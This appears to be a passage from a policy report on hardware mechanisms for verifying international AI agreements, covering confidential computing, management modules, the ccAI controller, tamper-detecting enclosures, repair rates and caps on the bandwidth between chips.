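Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from the company that runs the servers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the design treats system administrators and input/output devices as potentially hostile. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU isolates and encrypts. The virtual machine and the accelerator exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, and only they hold the keys. This design also treats a verifier's card as an untrusted device.

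In its trusted-computing release notes, Nvidia (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, the generations that include the H100 and the GB200. GPUDirect RDMA is also absent from the notes' list of features that Nvidia might enable in a future release. With confidential computing on, the verifier can therefore get a signed statement about the software, but the card can't read memory. The card can read memory only if confidential computing is off, and the data then travels unprotected through the prover's server.

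Newer hardware does not clearly remove the obstacle. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across the rack, which makes unapproved reading harder. TDISP, a protocol that extends the trusted environment to PCIe devices, might eventually let approved devices join that environment, while a companion standard encrypts the link. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes using TDISP to connect an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine, which requires support in the CPU, the accelerator and any switch between them. A verifier's card would also need permission to read the accelerator's memory, which this connection does not provide.

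Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to relax the block anyway, so that confidential workloads could run efficiently across several servers. Relaxing it only for network cards would favour an interlock in the network card over a separate plug-in module. For now, designers of a retrofit for Hopper or Blackwell servers should assume that the block applies.

The mode is also hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points to its proprietary components and undocumented functions. A verifier that relied on the mode would have to trust Nvidia's design as well as the prover's installation.

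### Replacing the management module

The management controller in each tray is itself a small computer. Under a standard called DC-SCM (Datacenter Secure Control Module), it sits on a removable module, so technicians can replace it without changing the motherboard. According to Petrie and Aarne, the NVL72 mostly follows the standard. Its module is about 10 percent smaller but has the same electrical connections, so a replacement would have to be made to a different size but could use the standard interface.

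Each tray needs only one module, so a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in GB200 racks would need 25,000 modules, compared with 150,000 interlocks for its network cards and BlueField processors. A faulty module would also be less likely to slow a training run, because the accelerators do not send their working data through it.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the controller already has access to temperatures, hardware inventory, firmware updates and performance counters, and it can control the server's power. A verifier's version of the controller could therefore switch off a whole tray of four accelerators, which the plug-in card could not do. However, an owner willing to break the rules openly could put the original module back or wire around the power control, so enforcement would still require a secure enclosure.

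The owner would also have reason to fear the module. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects could be catastrophic if the wrong party gained access to the controller. A rival state is an obvious example. The module might also be able to read HBM over PCIe, in which case a thief could send the weights out through its separate network connection. One answer is to leave ordinary management to the operator's own chip and put beside it a small guarantee processor that has few permissions and no network connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest using only part of a component in this way because it would be simpler to design and audit.

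The module's readings are easy to falsify. The module collects them from other chips on the board, and the owner could replace one of those chips with one that reports lower power use. Even accurate readings would mainly show how heavily the accelerators were being used. They would not identify the model or show whether it was being trained.

Confidential computing removes much of this information too. In that mode, Hopper and Blackwell chips give the management controller only anonymous data about the card's health. They also disable their performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip was doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but according to Nvidia's release notes, a chip started in developer mode fails attestation. Power sensors elsewhere on the board would still work because they do not depend on the accelerator.

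A management processor can have more control without carrying the data. In Vera Rubin trays, Nvidia's BlueField Astra system connects a BlueField processor to the network cards through dedicated links, so that cloud companies can manage the cards from that processor. A guarantee processor with such links might be able to stop a card from sending data without having to process 100 gigabytes per second. But Nvidia builds these links into the tray, so installing a new management module in a GB200 would not add them.

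### ccAI, a controller in front of the accelerator

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting confidential computing, but cloud companies still use many accelerators without it. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the computer-architecture conference MICRO, tries to add this protection with a separate piece of hardware. The team comes from two universities in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and the Chinese technology company Ant Group.

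Their controller sits between the accelerator and the server's PCIe bus, so everything the two exchange over PCIe must pass through it. This makes it an interlock, although it is much closer to the accelerator than the network card is. It examines the header of each packet, which gives the type of request, the sender, the recipient and the memory address, and then does one of four things:

- It blocks packets from unauthorised senders.
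- It encrypts or decrypts sensitive data, such as model weights and users' questions, and checks that nobody has altered it.
- It checks commands and other less sensitive data for alterations but does not encrypt them.
- It passes harmless packets, such as routine status requests, straight through.

A small program in the confidential virtual machine does the matching encryption at the other end. The accelerator receives unencrypted data, so neither its driver nor the customer's software has to change. When a job ends, the controller can restart the accelerator to clear its memory.

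Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel FPGA and tested it with five accelerators: Nvidia's A100, T4 and RTX 4090 (which the paper calls the 4090Ti), Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. The table shows how much longer it took to generate a complete answer.

| Test | Accelerator | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one request at a time | A100 | 0.05–0.71% |
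| The same model, up to 96 requests at a time | A100 | 0.50–5.67% |
| Nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters | A100 | 0.02–4.76% |
| PCIe connection cut to a half or a quarter of its speed | A100 | 4.45–4.55% |
| One request at a time on each accelerator | All five | 0.34–2.40% |

The paper gives an overall slowdown of 0.05 to 5.67 percent, but in one of its tests the wait for the first word of an answer rose by 6.13 percent. These results depended on careful engineering. An earlier version of the system, which exchanged many more small messages with the controller, took roughly eight to ten times as long to answer. Wang and colleagues contrast their figures with slowdowns of more than 20 percent that other researchers measured for the H100's built-in mode, but those tests used different hardware.

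The slowdown is close to the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne thought owners might accept under regulation, but only for inference on a single accelerator. Wang and colleagues did not test training. Each controller serves one accelerator, and its filter accepts memory requests only from the authorised virtual machine, so direct transfers from a network card would need new rules. Traffic over NVLink bypasses the controller.

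The controller does not yet fit the servers that matter most for frontier training. It does not support Nvidia's SXM connector, which is common in H100 servers. Wang and colleagues say they could adapt it to another connector if that connector sent data in units with readable headers and the format were public. In a GB200 tray, the accelerators and their CPU share a board and communicate through a form of NVLink, so there is no slot between them for the controller.

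### What ccAI assumes about physical attackers

Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the server's operating system, can read and alter signals on the PCIe bus, and may tamper with the accelerator, the controller or the connection between them. Encryption protects the bus but not the short connection behind the controller, where the data is unencrypted, so the design seals the controller and the accelerator in one chassis. Sensors inside measure conditions such as pressure and temperature. A security chip periodically reads the sensors and includes the results in its attestation, so a remote user can check whether somebody has opened the chassis.

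This makes the chassis tamper-evident. The paper does not describe any way to destroy keys or disable the accelerator when the sensors detect a break-in, and it reports no attempts to defeat the seal. An attacker might also be able to act between sensor readings or feed the security chip false ones. The design does not address attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. It also relies on the accelerator's firmware being trustworthy and the CPU's confidential virtual machine being secure, but a data centre's owner can take the CPU to a laboratory to attack it.

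The larger difficulty in using ccAI for verification is that it protects a customer from a cloud operator, and in a treaty both may be on the same side. The prover would own the virtual machine, hold the encryption keys and set the packet filter's rules. A verifier would need to control part of the controller and add a function that records or checks the workload. The controller is well placed for this because it handles the commands sent to the accelerator as well as the data, which a network card cannot do.

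An observing version could also be much simpler. The packet filter used only about 5 percent of the prototype's basic logic blocks, while the circuits that encrypt and check data used 80 percent. Rival states would find it easier to audit a device with little more than the filter, though the traffic on the bus would then be unencrypted.

### Ease of installation and ease of deception

The management module is the easiest of the three to install but provides the most indirect information. The plug-in card can read the model itself, but only through a route that the prover's server provides. The ccAI controller does not depend on that route, because the accelerator can receive data over PCIe only through the controller. But this design requires a device for every accelerator, a sealed chassis and a connection that the newest racks do not have.

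Petrie and Aarne recommend the less disruptive components if developers can expect little help with deployment, though they accept that these offer weaker security and fewer capabilities. Combining the card with the management module would help somewhat. A prover that showed the card a small model answering questions would also have to make the module's power readings match, at moments it could not predict. That could deter a company that feared whistleblowers and inspections. A state with its own hardware laboratories could still falsify both sets of readings inside the same tray, unless an enclosure kept its engineers out.

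## Sealed enclosures that detect tampering

Banks already use small, sealed computers called hardware security modules (HSMs) to keep cryptographic keys secret from their own employees. An HSM stores the keys and uses them, for example to check card PINs, without revealing them. An enclosure for AI hardware would likewise keep the owner's engineers away from a guarantee processor and its measurements, but it would have to surround a much larger and hotter machine.

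### Hardware security modules and FIPS 140

Since the late 1990s, IBM has sold hardware security modules that run a customer's own programs. Its 4765 model is a PCIe card with a tamper-resistant enclosure around its processors, random-number generator, clock and tamper-detection circuit. Batteries preserve part of the card's memory when the server is off.

The US government's FIPS 140 standard sets four security levels for such devices. Their physical requirements are roughly as follows:

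| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unencrypted keys, with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

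At level 4, a laboratory tests whether someone can get through the envelope before the module erases its keys. The laboratory also pushes the temperature and voltage outside their normal ranges, and the module must shut down or erase its keys. The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, adds a requirement to protect against attacks that disturb the circuits to cause errors.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of these, but in 2001 two Cambridge researchers had published a successful attack on an older IBM model, the 4758. The researchers left the enclosure intact and extracted the module's keys through a flaw in its banking software. A sealed guarantee processor would also need software that could withstand attacks through its ordinary connections.

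A level 4 certificate is limited evidence that an enclosure would work for AI chips. The standard is for protecting secrets, so a module that erases its keys has succeeded even if the attacker still has a working processor. HSM makers also publish little about their sensors, because secrecy makes attacks harder. A rival state could hardly accept an enclosure it was not allowed to examine, so a treaty would need a design that still worked when attackers knew how it was built.

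### How an enclosure detects a break-in

Many enclosures contain a mesh of thin conductors. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store charge). A drill that cuts a conductor or presses two together changes the reading. Joints are an obvious place to attack because the mesh ends there. The 2020 patent *Tamper detection at enclosure-to-board interface* describes a cover whose sensor continues around the edge that meets the circuit board.

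The measuring circuit needs power even when the device is in storage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) notes that using batteries for this shortens the device's life and makes it more sensitive to its surroundings.

An enclosure can avoid this by using the mesh itself as a key. Tiny variations in manufacturing give every mesh a different pattern of capacitance, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns that pattern into a secret number. The process has four steps:

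1. Before the device leaves the factory, it measures its mesh, derives a key from the pattern and encrypts its secrets with that key.
2. It deletes the key and stores only the encrypted secrets.
3. Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh again, derives the same key and decrypts the secrets.
4. If someone has drilled through the mesh in the meantime, the pattern has changed. The device derives the wrong key and cannot recover the secrets.

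The enclosure therefore protects its contents even without power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests the device could also keep measuring the mesh after startup to detect later attacks. Researchers presented a battery-free envelope of this type, B-TREPID, in 2018, according to the references in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025).

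It is difficult to design an enclosure that tolerates ordinary changes in its environment but still detects a small hole. This could be especially hard near an accelerator, whose temperature rises and falls with its workload. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also use fine probes or a laser to read the key from the device's wiring while the key is in use. The designer would have to place that wiring where nobody could reach it without first destroying the mesh.

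An enclosure can also use radio to detect a break-in. A transmitter inside sends out a signal, the walls and components reflect it, and a receiver records the pattern, which changes when a tool enters. This could suit a large enclosure because it can monitor the whole interior, though fans and other moving parts might also disturb the signal. Researchers used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, so its ability to detect other materials was unproven.

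Other sensors protect against attacks that do not require a hole. Extreme cold can make memory retain its contents after it loses power, so an attacker might freeze a device to stop it from erasing its keys. Temperature sensors can detect this, and voltage sensors can detect attempts to make a circuit skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne also mention sensors for radiation and laser light. They suggest spreading many sensors through the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not succeed by disabling just one.

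More sensors also mean more false alarms. If a data centre had 100,000 accelerators in sealed racks of 72, and each rack had 20 sensors that each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years, there would be about 28 false alarms a year. If every alarm permanently disabled a rack, the owner would lose 2 percent of its accelerators each year.

### What the enclosure does next

For verification, erasing the key that signs attestations can be enough. The accelerator may still work, but it can no longer produce valid statements about its use. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. If the enclosure also protects a model, it must delete the weights and any other confidential data.

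For enforcement, the enclosure has to disable the chip itself, because an accelerator without its keys can still train a model. Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do this:

| Method | Possible on existing chips? |
|---|---|
| A circuit beside the die damages it with excess voltage | Yes, because the die does not have to change |
| One-time switches throughout the die make it permanently inoperable | No, the designer has to build them in |
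| A reactive material on the chip's surface destroys it with heat | Perhaps, but the idea is experimental |

A physical unclonable function (PUF) could disable an accelerator without damaging it. The manufacturer would encrypt firmware that the chip needs in order to run, and a break-in would destroy the key. But one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak the unencrypted firmware, and a single leaked copy might unlock every accelerator of that type.

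Commercial HSMs also have reversible responses. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the company's Luna modules lock when they detect tampering and stay locked until an authorised person clears the event or someone resets the module. In a treaty, unlocking could require approval from both sides. A false alarm would then mean an inspection and some lost time for the owner, but no lost hardware. This kind of lock suits verification better than enforcement, because an owner that had openly left the treaty would have unlimited time to try to bypass the lock.

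A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler still, because it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2–10 person-years, and they aim for deployment within one to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It lists designing tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties of a full flexHEG.

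The simpler enclosure makes inspections more important. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that hardware that is only tamper-evident needs random inspections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that there are limits to how thorough such inspections can be. Inspectors would also depend on seals, which people have often defeated in other industries. Cameras and other automatic sensors could help. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that these could detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute, so the owner would have little reason to refuse them.

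### Getting the heat out

An HSM can be a closed box because it gives off little heat. A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, so a card powered only by the slot gives off no more than that. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, 16 times as much, and newer chips can exceed this.

The enclosure can either pass between the chip and its cold plate or contain both. A layer between them has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The two dies of a B200 together cover roughly 16 square centimetres. If all 1,200 watts of the chip's heat passed through a plastic film of that area, a tenth of a millimetre thick, the chip would be about 375°C hotter than the plate and fail. A ceramic layer that conducted heat 500 times better would add less than one degree, but the designer would have to build the sensor into the ceramic.

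If the enclosure contains the whole cooling system, air or liquid has to cross its walls. A server with eight H100s gives off about 10 kilowatts of heat. Removing it with air that warms by 15°C takes more than half a cubic metre of air per second, so the vents have to be large. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could detect any change in the foam's shape.

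Some HSMs already have vents. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes baffles behind the vents that stop people from inserting objects, and a removable lid with a security seal and tamper switches. This is only modest evidence that a ventilated enclosure could protect an accelerator. According to Entrust's newer manual, *Physical security of the HSM*, the outer box responds to tampering, but the FIPS boundary is a smaller module inside it, at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

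Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. About three litres of water per second, warming by 10°C, could carry away all 120 kilowatts from a GB200 rack. That flow would need a pipe roughly four centimetres wide in each direction. The pipes could pass through the wall with a protective layer that lets the liquid through. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall. This would leave no open path for a tool, but it would probably put pumps inside the sealed area, where they would be hard to repair.

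A sealed GB200 tray would need both pipes and vents, because fans cool some of its parts. The fanless Vera Rubin tray would be easier to seal.

### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

A larger enclosure is usually faster to develop because designing it requires less knowledge of the accelerator inside. It could also fit standard dimensions, such as those of the open rack design that the NVL72 uses. The enclosure's size determines which links an attacker could reach from outside, and therefore how much data the accelerators would have to encrypt. The table uses the earlier H100-based estimates of the encryption burden for the network card and NVLink.

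| Boundary | How heat gets out | Main links that cross the boundary | Encryption burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip with its HBM | Through the boundary to a cold plate | NVLink and PCIe | About 4% |
| One GB200 tray | Pipes and vents | NVLink and network cables | About 4% |
| One GB200 rack | Pipes and vents | Network cables | About 0.4% |

A chip-sized enclosure has the smallest surface to defend. To alter logic on the die, an attacker would probably need advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. The manufacturer could add the enclosure early in the supply chain or bond protection to the silicon, as AMD has done for a line of programmable chips (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). To fit enclosures to chips already in data centres, technicians would have to remove the cooling from each chip.

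A rack-sized enclosure keeps the NVLink traffic inside, which solves the main problem with an interlock in the network card. However, an attacker who gets through the wall gains access to 72 accelerators at once, and the enclosure's larger surface has more room for flaws.

Large enclosures also make random inspections less effective. Suppose the owner of 100,000 accelerators wants to tamper with about 1,000 of them, and an inspector examines 3 percent of the enclosures and recognises nine in ten of the broken seals among them. If each tray is sealed, the owner has to open 252 trays, and the chance that all of them escape notice is about 0.1 percent. If each rack is sealed instead, the owner has to open only 14 racks, and the chance rises to 68 percent. To bring it back to 0.1 percent, the inspector would have to examine about 600 of the 1,389 racks instead of 42.

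The boundaries can also be nested. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a larger enclosure around chip-sized ones to make it harder for attackers to get tools near the chips. Harack and colleagues propose making separate claims about chips, groups of chips and whole data centres, so that a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently. They also consider shielding a whole pod, which would need even fewer enclosures but would expose more hardware whenever someone opened one.

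### Repairs

A bank can replace an HSM that fails, but the owner of a sealed rack cannot afford to discard 72 accelerators whenever one stops working. The rack must therefore be repaired, and every repair is an opportunity to tamper with the other accelerators.

Meta's Llama 3 training run gives an idea of how often this problem might arise. Of the 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected. The run used 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, or about 21.2 million accelerator-hours, which works out at one unexpected interruption per 50,700 accelerator-hours. Dividing this by the number of accelerators in an enclosure gives the average time between interruptions:

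| Accelerators sealed together | Time between unexpected interruptions | Time between hardware-related interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years | 7.4 years |
| 4 (a GB200 tray) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 8 (an H100 server) | 264 days | 338 days |
| 72 (an NVL72 rack) | 29 days | 38 days |

The right-hand column uses the 78 percent of unexpected interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware. Repairs would be less frequent than either column suggests, because some faults disappear after a restart and others occur in network equipment outside the enclosure. The figures come from H100 servers, and liquid-cooled racks contain different parts that may fail more or less often.

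A larger enclosure exposes more accelerators at each repair, though it does not change how many fail. At Meta's rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 hardware-related interruptions a day. If one in ten required a technician to open an enclosure, technicians would open about four a day, exposing about 15 accelerators in sealed trays or about 270 in sealed racks.

Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre at the start, then return when the owner wants to replace failed parts, when the verifier demands a visit, and at random. They consider frequent inspections of every chip infeasible, but think a reasonable number of inspectors could cover these limited visits. At four openings a day, a large data centre would probably need inspectors permanently on site. The inspectors would have to watch each repair as well as replace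 the seal, since a technician could use a genuine fault as cover for planting a device. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make maintenance procedures part of the enclosure's design.

### Sealing in spare accelerators

As an alternative to frequent repairs, Petrie and Aarne propose over-provisioning the enclosure with more accelerators than the owner needs, just as a solid-state drive contains spare memory. Whether this would work depends on how many faults are permanent. The table shows what would happen to a rack of 72 accelerators left unopened for five years if they failed independently and at the rate implied by Meta's hardware-related interruptions.

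| Share of those interruptions that permanently disable one accelerator | Accelerators lost after five years | Average capacity lost over the five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3% |
| 25% | 11 | 8% |
| 50% | 21 | 15% |
| 100% | 35 | 27% |

If the share is 10 percent, a sealed rack looks practical. An owner whose software could adapt to the remaining accelerators would lose only about 3 percent of the rack's capacity on average. An owner who needed 72 working accelerators for the full five years would have to start with 81 for a 96 percent chance of success. The nine spares would increase the number of accelerators by 12.5 percent, a cost that Petrie and Aarne's rough limits would allow only with high-level political backing. The spares could do useful work until needed, which would recover some of the cost.

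If half of the interruptions were permanent failures, the rack would lose more than a quarter of its accelerators in five years, and the owner would almost certainly want to open it. Operators of large clusters could determine the actual share from their repair records. Petrie and Aarne list how often maintenance is needed, and how far operators could reduce it, among the main uncertainties for future research.

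Spare accelerators do not protect against failures in shared parts. Each CPU in a GB200 tray serves two accelerators, and a coolant leak or a failed NVLink switch could affect many more. The enclosure would need spares for some of these parts too. The effect of a failed accelerator also depends on the network's layout. Accelerators in an NVL72 communicate through central switches, so the rest can continue if one fails. Google's TPUs pass data through neighbouring chips, so one failure also disrupts the routes between others.

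### TamperSec's enclosure

TamperSec, a start-up founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. The company says its product would prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The product is meant to stop attackers from stealing model weights or other confidential data, or from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip.

TamperSec's job advertisements suggest an enclosure based on a conductive mesh, similar to those of existing HSMs. The company sought an electronic engineer to develop sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding, and to test them under heat stress and electromagnetic interference. An embedded-systems engineer would write the code that monitors the sensors. In another advertisement, *Cofounder*, the company offered an equal share of the founders' equity, which suggests that it was at an early stage.

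Neither advertisement describes a finished enclosure or any test results, and no independent attempt to break one appears to be public. No published account describes how the enclosure would remove heat, or whether it would surround a chip, a board or a server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites TamperSec as previous work on tamper-evident chips, but the company's plans are not yet evidence that such an enclosure works.

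### Attacks by states

Enclosures can still be useful against states, even if states can probably defeat the best current ones, as Petrie and Aarne believe. A state has to find a method of attack only once, but it then has to apply that method to each enclosure. The cost of these repeated attacks is uncertain because it depends on how long each one takes, how much specialised equipment the state has, and how often the attack destroys the accelerator.

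Sealing accelerators individually could give much more protection than sealing whole racks. If a team needed a week to open one enclosure without triggering its response, 100 teams would need almost two years to free 10,000 individually sealed accelerators. If the accelerators were instead sealed in 139 racks of 72, and each rack also took a week, the teams would need about ten days. Other countries might be able to respond to an open violation within two years, but not within ten days. A rack would take longer than a single accelerator to open without triggering the response, but it would have to take 72 times as long to give the same protection.

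The enclosure could be weaker if someone else guarded the building. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a forum post, considers accelerators kept in a facility similar to a military base. It assumes that an attacker could still steal them but would need months to put them to use. The enclosure would only have to delay the attacker, so its designers could allow for maintenance and would not have to find every flaw in advance.

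This argument works when the guards and the likely attackers are on different sides. It could apply to accelerators that a state agreed to keep in another country. When a state keeps its accelerators on its own territory, the guards work for the party that might break the seal. The state could expel the inspectors on the day it left the treaty, and the enclosure would then have to resist the state's engineers for as long as they kept trying.

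## Limiting the links between chips

Interlocks and enclosures help a verifier establish what each accelerator does. Capping the links between accelerators would instead limit how many can work on one training run, without requiring the verifier to read any data.

Developers usually spread a large training run over many copies of the model, each of which calculates gradients on its own share of the data. The copies average their gradients before the next step, so every few seconds the network has to carry about as much data as the model itself contains. Copies that answer users' questions do not need to exchange data. A verifier could therefore allow fast links within small groups of accelerators and only slow links between groups. Each group could still serve users, but thousands of accelerators could not efficiently train one model together.

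The size of the group limits both computation and memory. One NVL72 rack would need 44 years to perform 10^26 operations, as mentioned earlier. Each group must also hold a full copy of the model, unless the owner splits it across slow links. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A GB200 rack, with 13 terabytes of HBM, could hold a training copy of up to about 800 billion parameters, and an eight-accelerator H100 server, with 640 gigabytes, could hold about 40 billion.

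### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

The United States has already tried limiting the links between chips. Its October 2022 export rules restricted chips that passed a threshold for processing power and could exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced its NVLink speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower version in China as the A800. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rules also covered chips that someone could reprogram to exceed the threshold, so slowing the links with a reversible software setting would not have exempted a chip.

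The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of 2.788 million accelerator-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. The engineers worked around the slower links by overlapping communication with computation, limiting how many servers each piece of data could visit, and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 main processing blocks for communication.

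The export rules slowed traffic inside each server of eight accelerators but did not limit how many servers a developer could connect. DeepSeek's accelerators still had connections of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between servers, similar to those in H100 clusters. The episode is therefore weak evidence against a much lower cap between groups, but stronger evidence against fixing a cap at the factory, because the manufacturer can design a product just below the threshold and regulators cannot change the chip afterwards. In October 2023 the United States dropped the bandwidth threshold and relied on processing power instead. That blocked further sales of both models to China but did not affect the chips already there.

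Later US proposals focused on the links between groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one that arose from a government request for comment. The proposal would limit chips to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside an authorised group. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

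### Capping chips already installed

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to cap the links between chips. The first, a fixed set, comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND and lets each accelerator communicate quickly only with named partners. The chips would test for altered firmware or extra accelerators, and would stop working if they found any. The second is an adjustable cap. Each chip would check its partners' cryptographic identities, and a regulator could change how many partners the chip accepted.

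Both versions would need new firmware signed by the manufacturer for chips already in data centres. Existing management software can map a whole cluster, but the owner could easily tamper with it. Firmware in a chip or switch is harder to alter but has information only about its immediate neighbours. The encrypted cluster formation described earlier could help by withholding keys from unauthorised partners.

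A fixed set complicates repairs because each replacement accelerator is a new partner. At the earlier estimate of about four repairs a day in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, someone might have to authorise about four new partners a day.

Outside equipment could impose a cap without new firmware. Technicians would disconnect the fast cables between groups of chips and route the remaining traffic through a slow gateway. The gateway's hardware could limit its speed, so inspectors would not have to trust software to enforce the cap. An old 10-megabit Ethernet port, for example, can carry no more than 1.25 megabytes per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such external limits as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative.

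An NVL72 rack is a natural group because its NVLink connections stay inside. The verifier would still have to check that data had no other route out through the rack's network cards, BlueField processors and management controllers. Inspectors could compare the cables with an agreed plan, seal unused ports and point cameras at the racks. A forbidden cable is easier to find than altered firmware, but the owner might hide a radio transmitter inside the rack, and blocking its signal would require metal shielding. Staff could also carry data on portable drives, so inspectors would have to control what people took in and out.

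A few compromised devices could also act as a bridge that passes averaged gradients between groups. To perform 10^26 operations in six months, an owner would have to join about 88 racks. Joining them might take only one hidden fast cable per rack, whereas evading a cap built into each chip could mean altering more than 6,000 accelerators. If the owner had 1,389 racks, and an inspector examined 3 percent of them and recognised nine in ten of the altered racks examined, all 88 would escape notice about 9 percent of the time.

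### Synchronising a 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients if each gradient takes two bytes. In a common method called ring all-reduce, the groups pass partial sums around a ring, then pass the averages around it again. With many groups, each one sends about 280 gigabytes and receives the same amount.

This transfer takes 5.6 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and about 37 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the accelerators need ten seconds to compute each step, the faster link can finish the transfer while they compute, but the slower one makes the whole run about 224 times longer.

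The owner could instead give each group different layers of the model. The groups would have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which is a word or part of a word. In Meta's largest Llama 3 model, these results contain 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. A link carrying 1 megabyte per second could handle only about 30 tokens a second. Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Even if engineers compressed the results a hundredfold, sending the results for that many tokens through one such chain of groups would take about 150 years.

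### Training with little communication

Chips can train a model together without averaging gradients at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a Google DeepMind method from 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and continue training from there.

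If they exchange changes every 500 steps, traffic falls by a factor of 500. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it by another factor of four, for a combined factor of 2,000. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods could make large training runs harder to detect and shut down. In a presentation of the work, Kryś and colleagues put the reduction in communication at three orders of magnitude or more.

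The table applies the 2,000-fold saving to the 70-billion-parameter model. It assumes ten seconds of computation per step and transfers that run in the background.

| Cap on each group | One full synchronisation | Slowdown of ordinary training | Slowdown with the 2,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 5.6 seconds | None | None |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 4.7 minutes | 28 times | None |
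| 1 gigabit per second | 37 minutes | 224 times | None |
| 1 megabyte per second | 3.2 days | 28,000 times | 14 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 26 days | 224,000 times | 112 times |

The earlier US proposal of a cap of 1 gigabyte per second would therefore no longer be an obstacle. To slow this run a hundredfold, the verifier would need a cap of roughly 1 megabit per second, about 400,000 times slower than a single 400-gigabit link.

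These savings have also been reported in practice. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described DiLoCoX, a system whose developers pre-trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit links. They believed it was the largest model trained effectively on a decentralised cluster at the time. They reported negligible degradation and a speed 357 times that of ordinary synchronisation on decentralised clusters, though this does not show that DiLoCoX matched the speed of a single data centre. For a model of this size, a full exchange over a 1-gigabit link would take about 57 minutes, and a 357th of that is about ten seconds.

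Frontier developers have their own reasons to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system for training across distant data centres with less bandwidth and more tolerance of hardware failures. An agreement that relied on a fixed bandwidth cap would have to remain effective despite progress that companies would fund anyway.

Less communication can reduce the quality of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart when they take more steps between exchanges, so their averaged change becomes a poorer approximation of the change that closely synchronised training would have produced. Compressing the updates can also reduce quality. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites training a tiny model with 22,000 parameters. After 40 exchanges, 5-bit updates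 had raised the model's error by 0.4 percent, 4-bit updates by 1.8 percent and 3-bit updates by 5.2 percent.

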